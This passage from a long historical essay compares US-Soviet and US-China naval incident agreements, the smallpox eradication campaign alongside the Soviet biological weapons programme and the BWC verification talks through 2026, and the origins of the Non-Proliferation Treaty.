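The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. In the meantime, the number of incidents fell without any agreement, then rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in an exercise called Okean.

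Redden and Saunders think Moscow agreed mainly because it feared escalation. In crowded waters, one collision could draw in other ships before either government had time to stop it, and both countries had large nuclear arsenals. Soviet ships and aircraft had also begun to spy on American forces much as the Americans spied on theirs, so both sides had crews at risk. Détente helped too. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter privately gave a more practical reason, saying that the navy's leaders doubted whether some of their young captains could handle a ship safely so close to the Americans.

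Naval officers negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In the main dispute, the Soviets wanted the agreement to specify how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question later. A fixed distance would have made violations easier to prove, but it would also have restricted how closely each navy could watch the other.

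### How the 1972 agreement works

The agreement allows the two navies to spy on each other but restricts how they do it. The Federation of American Scientists lists its provisions, of which these are the most important:

- Ships must keep a safe distance from the vessels they are watching and stay out of the other side's formations.
- Ships must not simulate attacks on each other, launch objects towards each other or shine lights on each other's bridges.
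- Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with great caution. They must not practise attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects nearby.
- Ships must use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre near each other, and must warn other vessels when submarines are exercising in the area.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

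A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy, and it applies only outside territorial waters.

Complaints go through naval attachés, the officers who represent their navy at an embassy, without first passing through the foreign ministries. Once a year, admirals from the two navies meet privately to review recent incidents. Before the first review, in May 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral John "Blackie" Weinel, told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians might sometimes be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also describes how the Soviet admiral arrived without his luggage and demanded to know where it was. Weinel falsely told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, and the Soviet admiral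 spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

The transparency–security trade-off hardly arises with these agreements, because a captain can photograph a violation without visiting a Soviet base. Neither side has much to fear from breakout, because a single violation brings little lasting advantage and the other navy can respond in kind the next day.

### Counting the incidents

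Accounts of the agreement consistently report that it reduced the number of incidents, but they give few figures. Winkler describes a substantial drop in the first ten years. John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book of that name, says he lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016, where the book ends. The total combines encounters with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, and the review gives no comparable total for the years before 1972. The count also depends on what officers thought worth reporting. Once an agreement defines violations, officers may report things that their predecessors would have ignored, which would make a real improvement look smaller. But the temporary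 drop in 1968 and 1969 shows that incidents could become rarer for reasons other than an agreement.

The responses to specific complaints are better evidence. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman, a hawkish member of the Reagan administration, had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet navy.

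### War, invasion and an airliner

Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, calls the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 the agreement's first major test. The two navies crowded into the eastern Mediterranean but did not clash. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid a clash anyway, so it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed.

The invasion of Afghanistan tested whether the two sides would keep talking. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow on 12 May.

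M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against delaying the review because a delay might let Moscow claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and because the review was the place to complain about the *Harlan County*. His argument prevailed. The United States kept the reviews but showed its disapproval by limiting the social events around them. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. In 1981, Soviet officers visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia instead of touring New York and Newport as an earlier delegation had.

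On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the procedure in the US–Soviet agreement, and the commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegation discussed its navy's conduct openly and worked hard to repair relations.

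This is the strongest evidence for the agreement, because the protest came during a severe crisis and Soviet conduct changed afterward. The testimony is all American, though. Captain Edward Melanson, a regular member of the US delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart. The navy therefore had its own reason to protect the talks from other Cold War disputes.

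The agreement did not prevent a clash in the Black Sea on 12 February 1988. Two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed into waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. They were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. Two Soviet warships warned them by radio and then rammed them.

The rules on accidents were of little use because the Soviet captains had orders to drive the Americans out and hit them on purpose. The agreement also didn't cover territorial waters. The two governments dealt with the underlying dispute separately in 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the law of innocent passage.

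The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, though its reviews were sometimes several years apart. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2016 and 2017 Russian aircraft repeatedly flew very close to American ships and planes. One fighter came within 50 feet of a patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. American and Russian officers still met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 and in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

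### The agreement with China

The MMCA mostly provides for meetings. These include an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want them. The two sides must agree on every agenda item, and they keep the details of their discussions private. Either side can leave the agreement on three months' notice. The agreement's text, available in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), allows the ministries to discuss how to avoid accidents but contains no rules for doing so.

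| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 | US–China rules, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Governments | Defence ministries | Defence ministries |
| Rules for manoeuvre | Yes | None | Yes, but voluntary |
| Mock attacks | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Discouraged |
| Complaints | Naval attachés and annual review | Meetings, if both sides agree to the agenda | Annual assessment at the 1998 agreement's meetings |

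The two sides also wanted different things from the meetings. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans came to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea and collided with it. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the MMCA seems to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. Military contacts between the two countries stopped for more than a year.

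In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. Chinese crews shone lights on its bridge at night and tried to snag its underwater listening equipment with a grappling hook. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement explicitly forbids shining lights on a ship's bridge.

The written rules improved in 2014. In April, navies around the Pacific adopted a voluntary code for unexpected encounters, with agreed English phrases and coloured flares (gCaptain, *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts*). In November, the American and Chinese defence ministries adopted their own rules of behaviour. They ran out of time to finish the rules for encounters between aircraft, which Andrew Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon* calls the most important safety issue between the two militaries. They completed those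 rules in September 2015.

Dangerous encounters continued after the 2014 rules. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon decided for itself what counted as risky, but even allowing generously for that, there is little sign that the rules had solved the problem.

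### Telephones and crisis meetings

The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone line. Like the 1963 hotline, it works only if the other side is willing to talk. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down the Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

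The MMCA meetings that China had cancelled over Taiwan resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts after the two presidents met in November 2023.

The meetings have continued through one serious quarrel since then. The two militaries met in April 2025, as a trade war was breaking out between their governments, and again that November. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that at the second meeting they reviewed typical encounters between their forces, much as the American and Soviet admirals used to do.

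Contacts increased in 2026:

- On 28 and 29 May, officers met in Hawaii to review how well the two sides were following the 2014 rules. The Chinese navy's statement afterwards objected to "close-in reconnaissance" of China, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).
- In September Trump and Xi agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
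- On 2 and 3 November a separate working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting, in Washington.
- From 18 to 20 November the two sides held their annual MMCA meeting in Shanghai and agreed on topics for 2027. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, presented the talks as a way of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen while the Shanghai meeting was under way. Talks held during a friendly summit are weak evidence that such talks would continue in a crisis over Taiwan.

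### Why the records differ

One explanation is that the American and Soviet navies were more equal than the American and Chinese navies. By 1970 the Americans and Soviets could follow and harass each other around the world, so both gained from restraint. When Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012, China could not watch American forces in the same way and had less to gain from protecting surveillance. Doshi (2020) argued that this was changing because the American and Chinese militaries increasingly met far from China and had similar interests there.

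China's navy has grown greatly, yet the Pentagon's count of risky intercepts rose after Doshi wrote. Naval strength also cannot explain why Chinese crews behaved so differently from place to place. They were cooperative and professional off Somalia, where both navies were fighting piracy, when China's navy was much weaker than it is now. The explanation is still partly right, because even with a larger navy, China has no surveillance programme off California to match the American one off Hainan. It therefore has less to lose than the Soviet Union did if both sides harass each other's patrols.

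A second explanation is that China objects to the American patrols themselves. The disputed encounters take place mainly in its exclusive economic zone, an area that usually extends 200 nautical miles from a country's coast and gives it special rights over fish, oil and other resources. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign military ships and aircraft may operate there freely. China says it may restrict them, and its military, in a statement quoted by Air University, has called American reconnaissance "the root cause of unexpected incidents". From this point of view, safety rules make the patrols easier to continue.

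A made-up example shows why China might refuse such rules even though it doesn't want a collision. Suppose unhindered American patrols do China 4 units of harm a year through lost secrets. Dangerous intercepts halve the number of patrols but add 1 unit of expected harm from accidents. China then suffers 3 units by intercepting and 4 by following the rules, so it intercepts. The rules become the better choice only if the expected harm from accidents rises above 2 units. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese leaders and officers considered the risk of escalation small and manageable, whereas Moscow in 1970 feared a nuclear war.

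The third explanation is political control. Chinese officials have repeatedly told the Americans that good political relations must come before progress on difficult military issues. Doshi adds that the Communist Party has been reluctant to give officers authority to manage a crisis. Phone lines between commanders are of little use if the Chinese officer needs Beijing's permission to speak.

The record supports the second explanation for the dangerous encounters and the third for the interrupted talks. If vague rules had caused the encounters, the 2014 rules should have clearly reduced them. Instead, risky intercepts became more common years later and declined after a meeting between the two presidents, which suggests that Chinese pilots were following policy. Similarly, the Soviet navy had observed the 1972 agreement for years but deliberately rammed American ships in the Black Sea when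 they entered waters from which Moscow wanted to exclude them.

Political control explains why China stopped meetings that had nothing to do with Taiwan and declined a call about a balloon. But control by a communist party does not fully explain this, because the Soviet navy was also under one, and the Soviet government let its admirals keep talking. The admirals gained prestige from the talks. According to Redden and Saunders, China's navy has the opposite incentive, because confronting American ships wins it public support and money.

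Jones (2019), an American naval officer, proposed replacing the MMCA with an agreement between governments modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet one. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* objects that such a deal would leave out the coast guard ships and fishing trawlers that China often uses instead of its navy. A broader agreement could include them, but it would not by itself give Beijing a reason to make American patrols safer.

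Redden and Saunders suggest that Japan could change that incentive by treating Chinese ships that carry out surveys in its exclusive economic zone the way China treats American ships. China would then have crews of its own to protect, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. But Japan and the United States would be weakening the freedom of navigation they want China to respect, and each additional confrontation could end in a collision.

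## The biological weapons ban and the eradication of smallpox

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a laboratory is growing germs for weapons or for vaccines, whereas a naval captain can see another ship break the rules. Soviet conduct in the 1970s shows why this matters. The Soviet Union worked with the United States to eradicate smallpox and supplied most of the vaccine, while also turning the smallpox virus into a weapon. It secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

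The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of those who caught it. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* cites an estimate that the disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all the century's wars.

### The Soviet proposal of 1958

In May 1958 a Soviet delegation attended the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) for the first time in the organisation's ten-year history. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from circulating at home by 1936, but travellers still brought the virus in from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan, causing hundreds of cases a year. Other countries without smallpox also had to keep vaccinating their people. Zhdanov argued that a single global campaign would cost less than vaccinating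 indefinitely. He promised 25 million doses of vaccine to start it, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington.

The assembly approved the idea by acclamation the next year, but governments gave little money. The WHO was concentrating on a US-backed campaign against malaria. By the mid-1960s that campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Manela thinks this is why President Johnson committed the United States in May 1965 to wiping out smallpox within ten years. The superpowers' rivalry for influence in those countries therefore helped produce their cooperation.

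Many governments still doubted that eradication was possible. In 1966 the World Health Assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and approved it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. The plan gave the campaign $2.4 million a year from the WHO's budget (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the campaign from Geneva.

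The Soviet Union donated more than 80% of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. This came to about 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, by the usual count. The United States was the largest financial donor. It budgeted $35 million over five years for a programme against smallpox and measles in 18 West African countries, and its Centers for Disease Control supplied staff. The Center for Global Development's *How do we know* puts the cost of the campaign at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. International donors paid $98 million of the total, and the countries that had smallpox paid most of the rest.

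### Finding and surrounding outbreaks

The WHO first planned to vaccinate 80% of the people in each affected country. Suppose one patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 80% are immune, the patient infects only one on average, and if immunity is slightly higher, the disease dies out.

This did not work well in practice. The medical review *Smallpox* reports that health workers in India and in West and Central Africa had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census, but smallpox kept spreading because so much of the vaccine was bad. Tests of the vaccines that countries planned to use in 1967 found that perhaps 80% were seriously substandard.

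The campaign replaced them with freeze-dried vaccine that could survive for more than a month at 37°C. Workers gave it with a new two-pronged needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose and took no more than 15 minutes to learn to use. They also began to concentrate vaccination around known cases, a method called surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination:

1. Every hospital and health centre sent a weekly report of its smallpox cases, even if it had none.
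2. When a report mentioned a case, a team of two or three people went there and searched for others.
3. The team vaccinated the patient's household and neighbours, so that the virus met a ring of immune people.
4. Workers traced anyone the patient might already have infected, vaccinated around them too, and kept watch until no new cases appeared.

Ring vaccination, which meant vaccinating the contacts of each patient, suited smallpox because the rash was easy to recognise and the virus had no animal host. People usually fell ill about 12 days after infection and rarely infected anyone before then. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease, so a team that reached a patient's contacts quickly could stop an outbreak from spreading.

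In India, reports of smallpox passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. The campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, for cases. They sometimes found hundreds where officials had reported none. Workers there and elsewhere also showed children a picture of a patient, because children between 8 and 12 usually knew who in the village was ill. India had its last case just over 18 months after the first search.

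Henderson considered good vaccine even more important than surveillance, because Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before setting up the reporting system. The number of countries where the disease was circulating fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. An international commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

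### Why neither side had to trust the other

The United States and the Soviet Union supported the smallpox campaign throughout the second half of the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the nuclear alert of October 1973. Unlike a limit on weapons, the campaign gave them almost nothing to cheat on. The WHO could count Soviet vaccine doses, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine quality. The United States could see whether vaccine had arrived, and the Soviet Union could see whether American staff were at work, without either country having to open a military base.

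Each contribution was also useful by itself. Soviet vaccine protected people in an Indian village whether or not the United States paid its share. If one superpower had withdrawn, the other would have lost a partner, but its own contributions would not have made it more vulnerable to attack.

Ending vaccination, however, left governments dependent on the honesty of any state that still held the virus. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and other countries followed as the disease disappeared. People born afterwards had no immunity, which made the virus a much more effective weapon. The WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of a few approved collections, eventually just one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, but it had no power to search for hidden stocks.

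### A ban without inspectors

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", a line quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

Nixon also had practical reasons for giving up biological weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones, developing them risked showing smaller countries how to threaten the United States. Nixon was also under political pressure. Americans were protesting against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve-gas test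 in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. His advisers thought the country was safer without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, with the Soviet, American and British governments as its official custodians.

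The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them as weapons. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). It covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, and it leaves doctors free to make vaccines. But it makes the legality of a flask of anthrax depend on its owner's intent, which inspectors can't measure.

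The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. An early British draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, and the United States did not insist on it, partly because it thought the weapons had little military value and that inspections would miss them.

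Germs are hard to inspect because they multiply. Some bacteria can double every half hour in good conditions, so with a large enough tank and enough nutrients, one gram could become about a tonne after twenty doublings, or ten hours. Nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal by weighing uranium because it does not multiply. A state that destroys all its biological weapons may still be able to replace them within weeks, which makes it much easier to break a ban quickly with biological weapons than with missiles.

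### Biopreparat

In about 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons for the army. Kanatzhan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), a doctor who became its first deputy director, said it had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 employees at its peak. He estimated that the whole Soviet programme, including the army's own institutes, employed about 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

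Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that in the 1970s the Soviet army was ordered to keep 20 tonnes of smallpox weapon in stock. He also said the army's preferred strain came from India, where Soviet doctors had been helping to eradicate the disease. In the late 1980s, scientists at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, developed a way to grow the virus on an industrial scale.

Zhdanov, who had proposed the eradication of smallpox, also took part in the weapons programme. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, wrote that Zhdanov chaired the secret council that coordinated its research on genetics. The programme had probably already caused a smallpox outbreak accidentally in 1971, when ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said 30 years later that a weapons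 test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak. The Soviet Union did not report it to the WHO.

Much of what we know about the smallpox weapon depends on Alibek. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed other former employees for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). They confirmed that the programme was enormous, though they doubted some of Alibek's more dramatic claims.

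### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation under the convention but received the same answer. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons, at first found the Soviet account plausible.

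Meselson was able to lead a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from their autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Meselson's colleague Jeanne Guillemin interviewed survivors and victims' families to find out where people had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at a military laboratory. Farther along the same line, farm animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

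Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on Monday, 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. In a 1994 article in *Science*, the team concluded that the laboratory had released a cloud of anthrax spores that day. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths.

Contaminated meat could hardly have produced such a pattern, so the study settled where the anthrax came from. But this took 15 years, and it depended on the end of the Soviet Union and on two pathologists who were willing to hide evidence. Such a study also needs victims to map, so it cannot detect weapons work that stays inside the building. Biopreparat continued for another decade after the accident.

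### Why Soviet leaders cheated

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek said he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to tell Moscow, falsely, that American work was continuing in secret.

This was probably not the only cause. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind under Stalin, who supported the false theories of Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and other scientists told the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons. They could use military money to rebuild their field, so they had reason to exaggerate both the opportunity and the American threat. The army already had its own biological institutes and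 did not want to close them.

The convention did little to discourage any of these people. Western governments got their first detailed account of Biopreparat in 1989, about 16 years after it was founded. In the repeated game described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a government that can cheat for 16 years prefers restraint only if its δ is at least about 0.96. This understates the temptation, because in that game the rival rearms when it discovers the cheating. The United States had already decided it did not want biological weapons, so it could not easily threaten to build them again.

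What the Soviet Union gained is less clear. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish how Soviet commanders planned to use their biological weapons. Soviet leaders may have continued simply because the programme was well established and stopping it would have meant admitting it existed.

### Defectors and visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban, but did not publicise it because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and on cutting nuclear weapons.

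Gorbachev denied that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme but let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At Vector, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the institute worked with smallpox, which it had no permission to hold. Senior staff quickly denied this. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts had a medical explanation for every piece of equipment.

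Soviet experts, including Alibek, visited American sites that December. He later wrote that the run-down buildings convinced him the United States really had stopped, although officials in Moscow still wanted a report accusing it. He defected to the United States in 1992.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, ordered an end to offensive work, and told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's civilian biological sites and work out rules for military ones later.

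The visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on equal access, so Russian experts inspected plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer and treated ordinary features as signs of a weapons programme. The three governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories, and the visits stopped. The Russian army's main biological institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk, have never admitted foreign inspectors. The State Department still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

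Western governments had more success moving former weapons scientists into civilian work, as part of a wider effort to secure the Soviet arsenal.

### The rejected protocol

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations at short notice.

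The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that inspections would not give confidence that states were complying or stop a determined cheat. He also said they would put American biodefence and companies' trade secrets at risk, and that the protocol could weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials. Some drug companies, including those that had received Russian visitors, had lobbied against routine inspections.

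Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed some of the secrets the United States had been protecting. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat existing vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. Washington would certainly have objected if it had found the same projects in Russia. The legal test is intention, so an inspection can expose a defensive programme without proving that it is defensive. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security unusually severe in biology.

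Supporters of inspections point to Iraq. UN inspectors compared its purchases with its hospitals' needs and found that it had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than the hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council had given the inspectors powers that no major country would accept at home. Even so, Iraq concealed the programme from them for four years.

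Both sides have a point, because inspectors are more likely to detect a large programme than a small one. Biopreparat owned factories far larger than its civilian output could justify, and the Soviet Union would have struggled to explain them to regular inspectors. A few scientists in one legitimate laboratory could escape detection by the same inspectors, and the release in Sverdlovsk showed how little anthrax it takes to kill dozens of people. Inspections could therefore make it much harder to prepare for biological war on a Soviet scale, but they could not show that a country had no biological weapons.

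### The working group since 2022

Serious negotiations on verification stopped for two decades after 2001. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only China voted with Russia. A month later the convention's members nevertheless set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects.

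President Trump unexpectedly told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Software might help spot suspicious research or purchases, but Fluegel says no expert expects AI to solve the problem alone, because the same equipment can make both medicines and weapons.

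The United States did not follow the speech with a detailed proposal. The Trench reports that a State Department official said at an American event in Geneva that December that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not describe a system for doing so. He listed uses such as helping governments fill in their reports under the convention and improving the screening of DNA synthesis. The working group missed its deadline the same month. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day.

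By February 2026 the members agreed that they should set up another working group specifically on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the bans on making and keeping the weapons, while many other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Some also wanted verification to cover the promise to share peaceful biotechnology. The members also could not agree on whether every measure had to be legally binding.

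Negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 60% of the text at the start of the February session and 93.5% by the end of the August one, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Agreement is less close than these percentages imply, because any member can still reject the whole text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia and Iran were the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Trade is another obstacle, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

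The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. Some delegates have privately asked whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. If the session succeeds, a conference in 2027 can set up the new group on verification, but its members will still have to negotiate any inspections.

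## Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and securing Soviet stockpiles

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons, even though they could not agree on how to inspect each other's nuclear tests. They worked together for decades to prevent it while remaining rivals. After 1991 the United States also spent billions of dollars making former Soviet weapons harder to steal or misuse. In both cases, the two governments worried mainly about who else might get a nuclear weapon.

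### The bargain over West Germany

In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. The next month, Kennedy warned publicly that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear states.

Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and about 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe since 1954. American troops guarded them, and only the US president could release them to allied forces in a war. West Germany wanted more say in how NATO would use them.

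The United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several NATO countries. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that American officials hoped the fleet would satisfy West Germany and remove its reason to build a bomb. Soviet leaders thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb, and they would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet.

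The fleet ran into political, military and technical problems, and NATO replaced it with a committee in which allies discuss nuclear plans without owning any weapons. This change made a treaty possible. In September 1966 American and Soviet negotiators spent a week at the Waldorf Astoria in New York and agreed on the main wording, which said that nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone.

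The wording did not mention the American weapons already in Europe. The United States told its allies in April 1967 that keeping them there under American guard was not a transfer, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies decided to go to war. Soviet officials knew of this interpretation and did not challenge it. In Alberque's account, the Soviet Union gave up its larger aim of weakening NATO in return for a guarantee that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

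*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) calls this an often overlooked agreement that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The two governments reached it while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. They signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, seven weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which delayed the Senate's approval until March 1969. The treaty came into force a year later.

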